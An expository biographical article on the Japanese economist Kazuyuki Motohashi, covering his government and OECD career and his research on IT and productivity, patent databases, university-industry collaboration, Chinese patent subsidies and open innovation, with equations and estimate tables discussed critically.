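# Kazuyuki Motohashi: His Career and His Research on Productivity, Innovation and AI in Japanese Firms

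## From the trade ministry and the OECD to the University of Tokyo

Kazuyuki Motohashi (元橋一之) is a Japanese economist who studies innovation and its effect on productivity. He is a professor at the University of Tokyo and a faculty fellow of the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a policy research institute in Tokyo. EconBiz's library record *Kazuyuki Motohashi* gives his birth year as 1961. He trained as an engineer and spent his early career as a government official. His research began with the economic effects of information technology, moved on to patents and the links between universities and companies, and now includes the use of artificial intelligence by Japanese firms. Most of it uses large datasets on individual companies, plants or patents, a kind of data he began working with in government.

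### The trade ministry

Motohashi received a master's degree in engineering from the University of Tokyo in March 1986 and joined the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) the following month. MITI was in charge of Japan's industrial policy and dealt with manufacturing, foreign trade and energy. In the decades after the war, it had steered the investment of whole industries through licences, credit and informal guidance. It became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in January 2001. According to his RIETI profile, Motohashi worked at the ministry on computer, industrial and energy policy. He also received an MBA from Cornell University in 1993.

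The ministry produced statistics as well as policy, and one of Motohashi's early studies, published in 1998, used its input-output tables to examine how far the Japanese and American economies depended on each other. An input-output table shows what each industry buys from every other industry. If the table joins two countries, purchases by American car makers from Japanese parts makers have a cell of their own. Let *x* stand for the outputs of all the industries, *f* for final demand (what households, governments and investors buy) and *A* for a matrix whose entries give the amount of each product that goes into one unit of every other. Output has to cover both uses, so

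*x* = *Ax* + *f*, and therefore *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*.

The inverse matrix adds up the purchases at every stage of the supply chain. When an American household buys a car assembled in Ohio, the calculation includes the Japanese parts in the car, the steel in those parts and the electricity used to make the steel, whereas customs figures include only the parts that crossed the border.

His RIETI profile still lists input-output analysis among his fields. An input-output table uses one set of coefficients for the whole steel industry, as if every steel maker bought the same inputs in the same proportions, so a ministry cannot use it to find out which firms a measure will help.

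### Paris, microdata and innovation systems

From August 1995 to June 1998 Motohashi worked in Paris as an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies. The OECD has little power to compel its members, and much of its influence comes from publishing statistics that compare them. Its Directorate for Science, Technology and Industry compared their research spending, patents and industrial performance. According to a biography by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, he worked in the directorate's Economic Analysis and Statistics Division, which focused on these figures.

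Two ideas that recur in his later work belong to this period. One is the use of microdata, which are records on single firms, plants or patents rather than totals for an industry or a country. Governments collect such records in censuses and business surveys, but they promise the firms confidentiality, so outsiders usually see only totals. In 1998 Motohashi wrote an OECD paper on how researchers could get access to confidential microdata. Removing a firm's name rarely hides its identity. For example, anyone who knows the car industry will recognise the largest car maker in a prefecture from its employment figure alone. A statistical office can blur the figures, admit researchers to a supervised room, or run their calculations for them and check the results. Each method protects the firms but limits the research, and researchers comparing several countries have to satisfy the rules of each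 one. Motohashi later worked on such comparisons himself. EconPapers' *Details about Kazuyuki Motohashi* lists a 2008 working paper from the US Census Bureau's Center for Economic Studies on computer networks and firm productivity in the United States and Japan.

The other idea is the innovation system, meaning the firms, universities, public laboratories, financiers and rules that together produce and spread new technology in a country. In a December 2004 interview with 神野, a staff member at his research centre, Motohashi traced his comparisons of national systems to his time at the OECD. The interview, *データから日本の産業競争力をミクロに分析* ("A micro-level analysis of Japan's industrial competitiveness from data"), also contains his clearest description of the Japanese system. He said Japanese companies were spending about ¥12 trillion a year on research and development, with the ten biggest spenders accounting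 for ¥4 or 5 trillion. (He called this nearly half, but it is about a third to two-fifths.) These companies ran their own laboratories and took products from basic research to the factory without outside help.

In Motohashi's account, the other parts of the system had adapted to this. Researchers seldom changed employers, so few left to found companies, and people in universities and industry did not know what the other side was working on. Banks supplied most of the finance and would not lend to risky ventures. When the state put money into venture capital, too few people knew how to use it. Reforming any one part would therefore achieve little while the rest stayed the same. Motohashi concluded that science policy is really economic policy. The government's science plan of the time encouraged researchers to move between universities and national laboratories but left companies out. Including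 companies raised questions that no science ministry could settle alone, such as whether an engineer could take a pension from one employer to the next.

The concept is hard to use as a guide to action because, if everything depends on everything else, it is difficult to decide where to begin or to test whether a particular reform worked. Firm-level records offered Motohashi a partial solution, since they can show which companies changed their behaviour and what happened to them afterwards.

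### Small firms, statistics and a doctorate

He returned to Tokyo in June 1998 as deputy director in the planning division of the ministry's Small and Medium Enterprise Agency. A year later he became head of the public affairs office in the Trade Policy Bureau. He then moved to the Research and Statistics Department, where his title, according to WIPO, was executive deputy director. In December 2000, while still an official, he received a doctorate in business and commerce from Keio University.

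His next publications combined the work of two of these offices, the one that ran small-business programmes and the one that held the records. RIETI issued two of his papers in December 2001. One was about building longitudinal micro-datasets for Japanese industry, which follow the same units from year to year. The other used plant-level microdata to evaluate Japan's policy for innovation in small firms. The OECD published a paper of his on that subject in 2002.

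A ministry needs records on individual plants to judge its own support programmes, because the total output of small manufacturers might rise for many reasons after a programme begins, and the total alone can't be used to separate them. With plant records, an economist can compare the plants of firms that received support with similar plants that did not, before and after. The comparison can still mislead. Firms that apply for help with innovation are likely to be ambitious, and officials pick the most promising applicants, so the supported plants might have grown faster anyway. Longitudinal records help with this by showing how each plant was doing before the support arrived, though they don't capture plans the owner had not yet acted on.

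### From official to professor

In April 2002 Motohashi became an associate professor at Hitotsubashi University's Institute of Innovation Research. His own account, on RCAST's page *Policy Research on Science and Technology Motohashi Laboratory*, also dates his move from METI to academia to that year. According to WIPO's 2004 biography, however, he held ministry posts "until this year". The two accounts may not conflict much, because from 2002 to 2004 he was also a senior fellow and senior manager of quantitative studies at RIETI, which the ministry created.

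The government set up RIETI in 2001 to do research that would be useful to METI but that officials, who change posts every year or two, have no time to do. Some of its staff work there full time, but Motohashi has been a faculty fellow since 2004, which means he does research for the institute while keeping his university chair. The position gives him colleagues, a place to publish and, most importantly, surveys. In the 2004 interview he was already drawing on a RIETI survey of how Japanese companies did research with outside partners. EconBiz lists 56 of his publications in the institute's main discussion paper series, and his entries on RIETI's own list run from December 2001 to a project on AI innovation dated February 2026.

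He joined the University of Tokyo in January 2004 as an associate professor at the Research Center for Advanced Science and Technology (RCAST). The university founded the centre in 1987 as a research institute without a fixed discipline, and it houses engineers, biologists and social scientists. Motohashi compared RCAST, where companies could deal with the university, to Dejima, the island in Nagasaki harbour where the Dutch could trade while the rest of Japan was closed to them. He had studied collaboration between companies and universities mainly from the companies' side, and at RCAST he could also ask professors how they saw the same projects.

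In 2006 he became a full professor, first at the centre and later that year in the Department of Technology Management for Innovation, part of the School of Engineering. His present title differs between official pages. RIETI's profile gives the professorship at RCAST at the top but lists the department as his post from 2006 onward. The national database of research grants, NII's *Motohashi Kazuyuki*, gives his affiliation in 2026 as professor in the Graduate School of Engineering. RCAST's *先端研マスターブック* (2026), correct to 1 July 2026, lists him under science and technology policy as a professor with his own laboratory and two assistant professors, but gives an e-mail address at the engineering department. Most likely, his chair is in the School of Engineering and he also runs the laboratory at RCAST, which was already listed in RCAST's *Research Book 2021* (2021). He also teaches in the university's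 public policy school, where GraSPP's *MOTOHASHI, Kazuyuki* lists him as teaching a course on science and technology in the academic year 2025.

The grants in NII's database show roughly how his interests have shifted since he left the ministry. The three he led between 2003 and 2009 were about information technology, first in Japan and then in comparison with the United States, China and South Korea. From 2011 to 2015 he had grants for an innovation database and an international comparison of open innovation, the practice of developing products with knowledge from outside the firm. Since 2018 most of his grants have been on academic research and its economic effects, and others on intellectual property and green innovation in emerging Asian economies. The newest runs from 2026 to 2028 and is about how universities and firms influence each other in science-based innovation.

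### Starting from numbers

Motohashi told 神野 that, having come from the sciences, he had wanted to argue logically from his first days in the ministry. He objected to loose claims in debates about spending, such as that China is somehow formidable or that public works money would do more good in information technology. Such decisions end in a sum of money, so in his view the argument has to be about quantities from the start. He would first use data to establish the current situation, then ask what happens when one parameter changes, such as how much comes back to the economy if the government puts ¥100 billion into collaboration between universities and industry. Only then would he turn the answer into a specific policy.

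In 2004 Motohashi was most concerned with whether Japanese industry had lost its competitiveness, as was often said. He wanted to check whether this was true before looking for a cause, and he thought Japan had no reason for pessimism. He said leading Chinese companies were still far behind a firm like Matsushita, but China's market was growing at 7 or 8 per cent a year and Japanese firms needed a strategy for it.

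Motohashi's argument for firm-level data was partly political. He argued that no policy is good for everybody, since budgets are fixed and favoring small firms takes money from large ones. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how many firms are old or new, how many sell abroad, and which ones the policy would reach. In the electrical machinery industry, for example, knowing that firms together spend ¥3 trillion on research is of little help to an official, who needs to know what each of several hundred companies is doing. The same reasoning led him to study individual patents, and at the time he was building a database of Japanese patent applications with colleagues at RCAST.

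The interview also includes an example of the whole procedure. Survey results showed that collaboration with universities raised productivity most among small firms, especially young ones whose business depended on research. Motohashi said this was because small firms are short of people and money, so they approach a university with a clear idea of what they want. Large firms, he said, have their own laboratories, whose researchers dislike bringing in outside technology and will say they could have developed it more cheaply themselves. He proposed that the government reserve part of a planned matching fund for joint projects for small firms and start-ups, and had been taking the proposal to METI and the education ministry.

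The step from the second stage to the third is the weak one. If small firms benefit from working with universities because only those with a clear plan do so, then a subsidy that draws in firms without a plan may produce much less than the survey suggests. The estimate describes firms that collaborated under the old rules, and the policy is meant to change which firms collaborate. Motohashi would presumably reply that a rough estimate is still better than none, which seems right for a ministry choosing between budget lines.

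He returned to the subject in *Economic Analysis of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy*, where his article on evidence-based policy discusses subsidies and tax breaks for company research, and reforms of the innovation system such as the promotion of university collaboration. Subsidies and tax breaks are easier to evaluate because some firms receive them and others do not. When the rules change for all universities, there is no unaffected group for comparison, so economists have to rely on differences in how strongly the change affected each institution or firm.

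In 2004, Motohashi chose productivity as the measure to start from. He reasoned that with its population about to shrink, Japan could not expect much growth from additional workers and would have to get more out of the labour and machinery it had. He had just finished a book on how much information technology was contributing to productivity.

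## How much information technology adds to productivity

The book came out in 2005 as 『ITイノベーションの実証分析』 ("An Empirical Analysis of IT Innovation"). That year Motohashi and the Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson also published *Information Technology and the Japanese Economy*, a comparison of Japan with the United States. Japanese firms, like American firms, had bought computers heavily in the 1990s, but Japan's average annual growth fell from 4.1 per cent in the 1980s to 1.4 per cent in the 1990s, while American growth sped up after 1995. Jorgenson and Motohashi suspected that part of the gap was due to the statistics, though many observers had concluded that Japan had missed the computer revolution.

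### Growth accounting

They used growth accounting, which Robert Solow introduced in 1957. An economy's output can grow because firms use more capital (machines, buildings, software), because people work more hours, or because firms get more out of the same capital and hours. Statisticians can measure the first two. Economists calculate the third, growth in total factor productivity (TFP), as the growth that the first two don't explain.

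One per cent more labour does not raise output by a full one per cent, since the workers have no more machines than before. Growth accounting takes the right weight from incomes. If labour receives 60 per cent of national income, one per cent more labour counts as 0.6 per cent more output. The justification is that employers in a competitive market go on hiring until the last hour of work brings in just what it costs, so pay reflects what labour adds. The same argument applies to capital, and to each kind of capital separately. With information technology split from the rest, the formula is

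*g*(output) = *s*₁*g*(IT capital) + *s*₂*g*(other capital) + *s*₃*g*(labour) + *g*(TFP),

where each *g* is a yearly growth rate and the three shares *s* add up to one. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, for an economy growing at 3 per cent a year:

| Source of growth | Share of income | Growth (% a year) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT capital | 0.05 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Other capital | 0.35 | 2 | 0.70 |
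| Labour | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| TFP (the remainder) | – | – | 1.25 |

Information technology's share of income here is only a twentieth, but it accounts for a quarter of the growth because the stock of IT grows so fast. It can also raise growth through total factor productivity (TFP), when the factories that make chips and computers become more efficient.

### Japan and the United States on the same definitions

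Estimates of how much information technology adds to productivity depend heavily on how a country's statisticians count software and computers. In their July 2003 newspaper column, *Contribution by Information Technology to U.S. and Japanese Economies is Equal*, Motohashi and Jorgenson wrote that Japan's GDP statistics counted software as investment only if a firm had ordered it custom-made, while the American statistics also included packaged software and programs that firms wrote for themselves. In Japan, these other kinds came to about ¥4 trillion in 2000, or close to 1 per cent of GDP.

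The other difference was in the official price of computers, which fell twice as fast in the United States as in Japan between 1995 and 2000, though both countries bought much the same machines. Statisticians treat the price of a given amount of computing as having fallen because a computer bought in 2000 was far more powerful than one bought for the same money in 1995. The faster the assumed fall in price, the more real investment a given sum represents. If spending on computers rises by 5 per cent, real investment grows by about 17 per cent when prices fall by 10 per cent, and by about 31 per cent when they fall by 20 per cent. An OECD report had used each country's official figures and found Japan behind.

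After converting the Japanese data to American definitions, Motohashi and Jorgenson found that IT capital had added about one percentage point a year to growth in both countries in the late 1990s. That was half of Japan's growth, which was about 2.1 per cent a year on the adjusted figures. TFP growth had picked up in Japan too. The countries differed in the contributions of other capital and, above all, labour, which reduced Japanese growth throughout the decade. The two economists blamed weak demand, arguing that firms had become more efficient but cut jobs because sales had not risen to match. Growth accounting can show that labour reduced growth but not why, so their explanation needs other evidence.

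The finding of equal contributions did not hold in the 2005 article. Their first full study, Jorgenson and Motohashi (2003), in *Economic Growth of Japan and the United States in the Information Age*, covered 1973 to 2000. The 2005 article covered 1975 to 2003 and put IT capital's contribution from 1995 at 0.54 points a year in Japan and 0.88 in the United States. The slump in technology spending after 2000 can't explain all of this change. If IT capital had added a full point a year in Japan from 1995 to 2000, it would have had to subtract about a fifth of a point a year over the next three years to bring the average down to 0.54. Jorgenson and Motohashi must also have revised their data or methods, and a result that changes this much should be treated as rough. Even after the revision, information technology still added a good deal to Japanese growth, and labour was still where Japan fell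 furthest behind.

### The projections and what followed

For the following decade, Jorgenson and Motohashi projected that Japan's potential growth would be well below that of the United States, mainly because its workforce would shrink. They expected output per hour to grow at much more similar rates in the two countries. The 2003 column cited an official forecast that Japan's labour force would peak at 68.7 million in 2005 and fall to 62.6 million by 2025, a decline of about 0.5 per cent a year. With labour's share of income at about 0.6, that decline takes 0.3 percentage points off annual growth. In the United States, they expected a growing workforce to add about one percentage point.

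They correctly projected that the United States would grow faster than Japan. From 2004 to 2013, GDP grew by a little under 1 per cent a year in Japan and a little under 2 per cent in the United States. This is only a loose test, because they projected potential growth, meaning growth in what an economy can produce without a slump, and the financial crisis of 2008 fell in the middle of the decade.

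The long-range labour forecast, however, was badly wrong. Japan's labour force shrank slightly until about 2012, then grew to nearly 70 million by 2024 because many more women and older people took jobs. Motohashi and Jorgenson had called for more women to work. Economic growth still stayed below 1 per cent a year. Many of the new jobs were part-time, so total hours did not rise with the number of workers, which is one reason growth accountants prefer to measure labour in hours.

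The two economists also warned in the column that computer chips might start to improve more slowly. The number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every 24 months before 1995 and every 18 months afterwards. Because so much of Japan's productivity growth depended on cheaper computing, a return to the slower pace would slow the whole economy.

Jorgenson, Masahiro Kuroda and Motohashi extended this kind of accounting to Asia in *Productivity in Asia* (2007), which they edited. It compares China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States industry by industry. A national total can hide an electronics industry that is growing much faster than the rest of the economy. Each added country raises the same problem of definitions, so readers have to trust the adjustments as much as the growth rates.

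### From the country to the firm

Growth accounting assumes that computers earn what they cost, a weakness that better statistics cannot fix. If a company bought a million dollars' worth of computers and left them in their boxes, the method would still count them as contributing to output, and the waste would show up as lower TFP. To find out whether computers make firms more productive, an economist has to compare firms that use them differently.

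Motohashi was already working on this question at the OECD. In July 1996 he presented *Use of Information Networks, Organizational Changes and Productivity* (1996) at a workshop of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. He concentrated on networks because a computer on its own may only replace a paper ledger, whereas linked computers can change how a firm works, for example by tracking stock and notifying a supplier when it runs low. In *IT, Productivity and Growth in Enterprises*, Atrostic, Boegh-Nielsen and colleagues (2002) put online shopping, the fashionable measure of the time, at under 1 per cent of American retail sales in early 2001 and thought it unlikely to explain much growth.

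The Japanese ministry had unusually good records for this purpose. Its Basic Survey of Business Structure and Activities covers more than 25,000 firms a year, all with at least 50 employees and ¥30 million of capital, and included questions about networks in 1991, 1994, 1997 and 2000. The 1991 and 1994 rounds covered what firms used their networks for. Unfortunately, the 1997 round dropped those questions, and the 2000 round concentrated on electronic commerce.

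Using the ministry's data, Motohashi (2001), in *Economic Analysis of Information Network Use*, separated networks that run the business itself from those that support the back office. Firms with the first kind tended to have more white-collar staff, outsource more of their production and be more productive. He developed the argument in *Firm level analysis of information network use and productivity in Japan* (2003), a study of manufacturers and distributors from 1991 to 2000 that appeared in a journal in 2007. Its main finding is that the gain in productivity varied with what a firm used its network for and when it had installed it, since the technology was changing so quickly. The study also found that computers and networks each contributed separately to productivity, so the network results were not simply due to firms having computers.

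### American and Japanese firms compared

Motohashi then worked with B.K. Atrostic and Sang Nguyen of the US Census Bureau on a direct comparison of Japanese and American firms. *Firm-Level Analysis of Information Network Use and Performance* (Atrostic, Motohashi and Nguyen, 2005), a conference draft, gives the detailed estimates. Because of confidentiality rules, Motohashi analysed the Japanese data and his co-authors analysed the American data, and neither side saw the other's records. To make the two datasets comparable, they chose single-plant manufacturing firms with more than 50 workers. The American data were for 1999 and the Japanese data for 2000.

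In both countries, value added per worker was about 29 per cent higher at businesses with networks. But these were also about twice as large, so the raw gap proves little. The authors therefore estimated an equation of the form

log(*Q*/*L*) = *β* × network + *a* log(*K*/*L*) + *b* log(*M*/*L*) + other characteristics + error,

in which *Q* is sales or shipments, *L* the number of workers, *K* capital and *M* materials. The other characteristics are the firm's size, its industry and its ratio of office to production workers. *β* then measures how much more a firm with a network produces per worker than a similar firm without one. They used ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients that fit the data most closely.

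| Sample | US observations | US estimate of *β* | Japanese observations | Japanese estimate of *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-plant firms | 5,033 | 0.048 | 3,755 | 0.029 |
| All manufacturing | 22,431 plants | 0.044 | 13,016 firms | 0.020 |

An estimate of 0.048 means about 5 per cent more output per worker, and 0.029 means about 3 per cent more. *Computer Network Use and Firms' Productivity Performance*, the final version, which the Census Bureau issued in 2008, still reports as its main finding that the link between network use and productivity is roughly twice as strong in the United States as in Japan.

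The American lead is uncertain. For single-plant firms, the American estimate has a margin of error of more than 0.03 either way, so the difference between the countries could easily be chance. For all manufacturing, the difference just passes the usual statistical test, but that comparison sets American plants against Japanese firms. The lead also depends on how materials are treated. The equation holds materials fixed, but in practice a firm that produces more also buys more of them. Materials had a much larger weight in Japan (0.728 against 0.461), perhaps partly because the Japanese figure may include costs such as advertising. If materials rise in step with output, the same estimates imply a larger gain in Japan (about 11 per cent) than in the United States (about 9 per cent).

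Atrostic and colleagues also looked at what firms did with their networks. Among American single-plant firms, the estimate rose from 0.016 for those running one business process over the network to 0.071 for those running four, but fell to 0.057 for those running five. In Japan, a network within the firm was associated with higher productivity, but there was no clear association for a network linking it to other firms, and no particular use mattered. The Japanese survey recorded uses only for firms engaged in electronic commerce, about 15 per cent of manufacturers, so it missed most firms that used a network for tasks such as stock control. Atrostic and colleagues said that fuller data would probably have changed the result.

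### Do networks make firms productive?

Firms that adopt networks may be the ones that would have done well anyway, as with small firms that join support programmes. Well-run firms can afford networks, so *β* could be positive even if the networks have no effect. Controlling for size and industry removes only part of this problem, because such a survey does not measure the quality of management.

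For the United States, the authors added each plant's earlier performance to the equation, and the estimates hardly changed. In earlier work, Atrostic and Nguyen had also made two-stage estimates, which replace a plant's actual network use with a prediction from other variables that should affect productivity only through the network. If successful plants were simply buying more networks, this should have reduced the estimate, but the estimate roughly doubled. This is somewhat reassuring, although an estimate can also grow because the predicting variables affect productivity in some other way.

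The Japanese evidence is weaker. In a 2004 seminar draft, Motohashi compared each firm with itself over several years, which removes the effect of any lasting advantage, such as a good manager. The effects of networks were still positive but no longer statistically significant. This does not rule out a benefit, because the method uses only firms whose answers changed between surveys, and changes in the survey questions would have made those answers less reliable. But it does mean that the 3 per cent figure for Japan is best read as a difference between two groups of firms, not as the gain a firm could expect from installing a network.

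Motohashi attributed the weak Japanese results to management. In *Japanese Companies, Particularly SMEs, Fall Behind in Strategic Use of IT*, he argued that networks were about as widespread in Japan as in the United States, but that many Japanese companies had installed them without reforming their procedures or organisation. He was most concerned about small and medium-sized firms. The joint study could not test this explanation because its equation had no measure of reorganisation. His 2004 draft offered some support for it, since networks seemed to benefit firms more if they already produced or did research jointly with other companies.

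## Patents, universities and the case for open innovation

A firm's accounts record what it spends on research but not what it invents, so Motohashi turned to patents. A patent gives its owner the sole right to use an invention, usually for 20 years, and in return the applicant must publish how it works. Each application is therefore a dated public record of the applicant, the inventors, the technical field and the claims, which define what the patent covers. Economists can use these records to follow thousands of firms over decades without a survey. Patents also cite earlier patents and scientific papers. Frequently cited patents tend to be more valuable, so economists commonly give them more weight.

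Firms keep many inventions secret, especially manufacturing processes that rivals can't inspect. How much firms patent also varies by industry, and drug companies depend on patents far more than most. Patent offices publish applications only after 18 months. Citations are a poor guide to where an idea came from. Using a survey of Japanese inventors, Nagaoka and Yamauchi (2014) found in *Scientific Sources of Corporate Inventions in Japan* that only 15 per cent of the inventions with important scientific sources cited them in the patent.

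### A patent database for Japan

In the early 2000s, researchers could download American patent records ready for statistical work, but anyone studying Japan had to buy the data from a commercial service at a high price. Akira Goto, an economist at RCAST, and Motohashi led the effort to build a free Japanese equivalent, which they described in *Research Policy* in 2007. The database is named after the Intellectual Property Institute in Tokyo, which distributes it. According to the institute's *IIP Patent Database* page, the data come from the Japan Patent Office's standardised files.

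The first version covered about 9.02 million applications from January 1964 onward that the office had published by January 2004, according to a 2008 yearbook article by Motohashi and Isamu Yamauchi. It recorded each application's filing and examination request dates, technical field, number of claims, owner, citations and the date the right ended. An update in May 2008 added the inventors. The team released it as a test version and asked users to report errors on a message board.

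Company names caused the most trouble. The patent office sometimes gave one company several identity numbers because its name or address appeared in different forms, or because different branches had applied. The team carefully merged these entries for large companies but could not fully merge those of other companies. Any they missed make one firm look like several smaller ones. The database also replaces a company's old name with its latest one, so a user can't always tell who originally applied.

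Once the names match, researchers can join the patents to company accounts, compare what a firm spends on research with what it invents, and study takeovers. In a study that RIETI (2026) summarised, YoungGak Kim and Sadao Nagaoka combined the database's 2024 edition with METI's business survey. They found that after a business group bought a company, the new subsidiary drew on its parent's patents about 18 per cent more, even after allowing for groups' tendency to buy companies whose technology they already share.

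### Do young firms gain more from universities?

Motohashi published the full survey evidence on young firms and universities that he had cited in his 2004 interview in *University-industry collaborations in Japan* (2005). A discussion paper, *Economic Analysis of University-Industry Collaborations* (2004), gives the details. Japan had passed laws in 1998 and 2000 to help universities license their technology and to let their researchers work for companies, nearly 20 years after similar American reforms. Motohashi wanted to know which firms were taking advantage of these changes and whether they benefited.

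In February 2003 RIETI sent questionnaires to 7,442 firms, nearly all the research-performing firms in METI's business survey, and received 802 usable replies. Almost 90 per cent of firms with more than 1,000 employees worked with a university, up from 84 per cent five years earlier. Among firms with 100 employees or fewer, the share had risen from 17 to 23 per cent. Small firms mostly wanted new products from this work, whereas the largest wanted to strengthen their own research. Small firms ran fewer joint projects, but the average project budget was ¥20 million in the smallest group of firms and ¥14 million in the largest.

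Firms that spent more on research were more likely to work with a university, which suggests that they needed their own expertise to use what the professors knew. In one version of the estimates, the effect of a firm's size depended on its age. The coefficient on the logarithm of employment was −0.80 + 0.29 ln(age), so among firms less than about 16 years old, smaller ones were more likely to collaborate than larger ones with the same research budget. Motohashi found almost no sign of this pattern in the data for five years earlier.

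To measure the effect on productivity, he linked the replies to the firms' accounts and estimated

ln(*V*) = *α* ln(*L*) + *β* ln(*K*) + *γ* ln(*R*) + *μU* + *νU* ln(*R*) + *ζU* × age + industry + error,

where *V* is value added, *L* employees, *K* capital and *R* research spending. *U* is 1 if the firm was working with a university in 1997 and 0 if it was not. For a firm without a university partner, 1 per cent more research goes with *γ* per cent more value added. For a firm with one, the figure is *γ* + *ν*. Motohashi found that *ν* was positive in 1997, 1998 and 1999, and largest among firms founded after 1970, while *μ* was too small to tell apart from zero. Working with a university thus seemed to raise the return on a firm's own research, and did little for a firm that had none.

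When he compared growth rates instead, to allow for lasting differences between firms, the extra return on research was no longer statistically significant, but collaboration was still associated with faster productivity growth in younger firms than in older ones. He found a similar age pattern in patents. For companies founded by 1950, the estimated effect of collaboration was 11.82 − 2.94 ln(age), which falls to zero at about 56 years, though the younger companies in this group were already nearly 50 years old. The same pattern appeared among companies founded since 1971, but not clearly among those founded in between.

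METI's survey leaves out firms with fewer than 50 employees, which excludes most start-ups, so the study mainly covers established small and medium-sized companies. Motohashi also pointed out that joint research is a risky investment for a small firm. The high returns might reflect only the firms whose joint research succeeded, or only unusually well-managed firms might have tried it. The evidence supports his claim that young firms can benefit from universities, but it is a weaker guide to how much a typical young firm would gain.

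### Chinese patent subsidies

Patent counts can mislead badly when a government pays firms to apply. Applications from Chinese inventors grew by about 30 per cent a year from 1999 to 2009, and by 2007 almost every province was subsidising them. Some provinces refunded the filing fee, and some refunded the fee for an examination, which an applicant in China can request up to three years after filing. Others paid a reward when the patent office granted the patent, from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet.

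Dang and Motohashi (2015), in *Patent statistics*, asked how much of the boom came from these payments. They matched company names in China's industrial survey with the patent records, which gave them 9,969 firms with usable research figures, of which 1,419 had applied for at least one invention patent. They then estimated

log(patents) = *α* log(research spending the year before) + *β* × subsidies + *γ* × other characteristics + constant.

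Firms that spent more on research applied for more patents, so the boom was partly real. To estimate the subsidies' effect, Dang and Motohashi took 86 firms with ten full years of data and predicted their patents with and without the payments. In the manuscript, they calculated that by 2008 the subsidies had raised a typical firm's applications by 23 per cent and its granted patents by 26 per cent. The abstract of the published version gives the increase as more than 30 per cent. An earlier study of whole provinces had found an increase of 60 per cent. Dang and Motohashi thought their figure might be too low because the firms that report research spending are mostly large.

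The rise in granted patents surprised Dang and Motohashi, since examiners ought to reject weak inventions. In an earlier draft, Dang and Motohashi (2013) had concluded that the subsidies did not affect the number of granted patents, which would have made that number a sound measure of innovation. They now suspected that firms were asking for less protection to win approval. For example, a patent on a cup with a handle covers more cups than a patent on a ceramic cup with a hollow handle and a silicone lid, but the second is easier to obtain because fewer existing cups fit the description.

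Chinese patent records had no usable citations, so Dang and Motohashi counted the nouns in each patent's main claim, reasoning that each added noun narrows it. They did this for 60,244 applications, leaving out those from the 12 biggest applicants, among them Huawei and ZTE. Refunds of the filing fee made an application less likely to be granted. Rewards for granted patents made it more likely to be granted, but were also associated with narrower claims.

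The results by type of owner do not fit this explanation well. Rewards clearly raised the approval rate only among private Chinese firms, and clearly narrowed claims only among foreign-funded firms. If firms were narrowing their claims to win approval, both effects should appear in the same group.

Other economists disagree about quality. Lin, Wu and Wu, in *Could government lead the way?*, used provincial data for 1995 to 2010 and found that subsidies raised the number of patents and improved several measures of their quality. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, describe a steady fall in quality as China rewarded quantity. It is still uncertain whether the subsidies made the average patent worse, but their effect on numbers is well established, and researchers who compare Chinese regions by their patents need to correct for it.

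### University patents and company scientists

Japan encouraged patents too, mainly through its universities. In *Examining the University Industry Collaboration Policy in Japan*, Motohashi and Muramatsu (2011) found that the reforms of the late 1990s increased the number of patents from joint work between universities and firms. But they warned that if a university insists on strong rights over an invention, its partner has less reason to bring the invention to market. *Impact of national university patenting on innovation* (2025), which Motohashi wrote with Kenta Ikeuchi and Seokbeom Kwon, uses data on individual researchers.

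Many company scientists publish their findings, which rivals can then read for free. Motohashi, Tsukada and Ikeuchi (2025), in *Do Corporate Scientists Contribute to Firm Innovation?*, examined whether the scientists' employers still benefit. They linked the papers and patents of Japanese firms by matching authors with inventors and by tracing the papers that patents cite. They found that company scientists contributed to their employers' patents through their own papers, and also helped their employers turn outside science into high-quality patents. They acknowledge that the papers may also help competitors. The citations probably capture only part of what these firms learn from science.

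### From modular production to the science-based economy

Motohashi first set out his case for opening up company research in a 2002 book with Haruhiko Ando, 『日本経済競争力の構想』 ("A Vision for the Competitiveness of the Japanese Economy"). Its subtitle describes modularisation as a strategy for an age of speed. A modular product consists of parts that connect in a fixed way, so different firms can improve each part separately. For example, a computer maker can buy a faster disk drive from any supplier as long as it fits the socket. Cars are less modular, so the designers of the body, engine and suspension have to keep adjusting to one another. Japanese companies were very good at this kind of coordination. Motohashi later summarised the book as arguing that they lost ground in information technology because the field changed too quickly for companies that did everything themselves.

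Motohashi (2014) developed the argument in 『日はまた高く』 ("The Sun Also Rises High"), published by Nikkei. The title echoes *The Sun Also Rises*, in which the journalist Bill Emmott predicted that economic reform would revive Japan. Motohashi was less hopeful about legal reform. He thought financial deregulation and new company law had changed little because firms kept their old customers and permanent staff.

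The book begins with manufacturing, where Japanese companies had grown by taking technology from the United States and Europe and making better products with it through constant small improvements on the factory floor. By 2014 South Korean, Taiwanese and Chinese companies were doing the same to Japan, and had already beaten it in some semiconductors and flat-panel televisions. In *Toward the Revival of Japan's Industrial Competitiveness*, a summary of the book's proposals, Motohashi wrote that even the car and machinery industries would probably lose their technological lead in the long run.

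Motohashi then argued that new products depend more and more on science. He called this the science-based economy and divided its innovation into two stages. In the first, science innovation, researchers turn a discovery into a technology that many firms can use. In the second, business innovation, companies work with customers to turn that technology into products and services. For example, a small biotechnology firm finds a possible drug and a large company develops it, or one company rents out cloud servers and others build services on them. No single company can do all of this well, so he concluded that Japanese firms should practise open innovation.

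He proposed that the government give universities more money. Between 2000 and 2010, university research funds had grown by about 5 per cent in Japan, 43 per cent in the United States and 41 per cent in Germany, and had more than quadrupled in China. He also wanted more support for small firms that work with universities, because they could pass university technology on to large companies. Finally, he called for new privacy rules and access to government data to help firms learn from their customers, as the machinery maker Komatsu did by collecting data from the equipment it had sold.

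His first premise has held up well. In 2023, for example, China overtook Japan as the world's largest car exporter. The second is convincing for drugs and computing but harder to establish for industry as a whole, because patent citations are a poor guide to the science firms use. The weakest part of his argument is the role of small firms as intermediaries. The 2003 survey suggested that young firms gained from working with universities, but Motohashi did not test whether large companies then obtained the technology from them.

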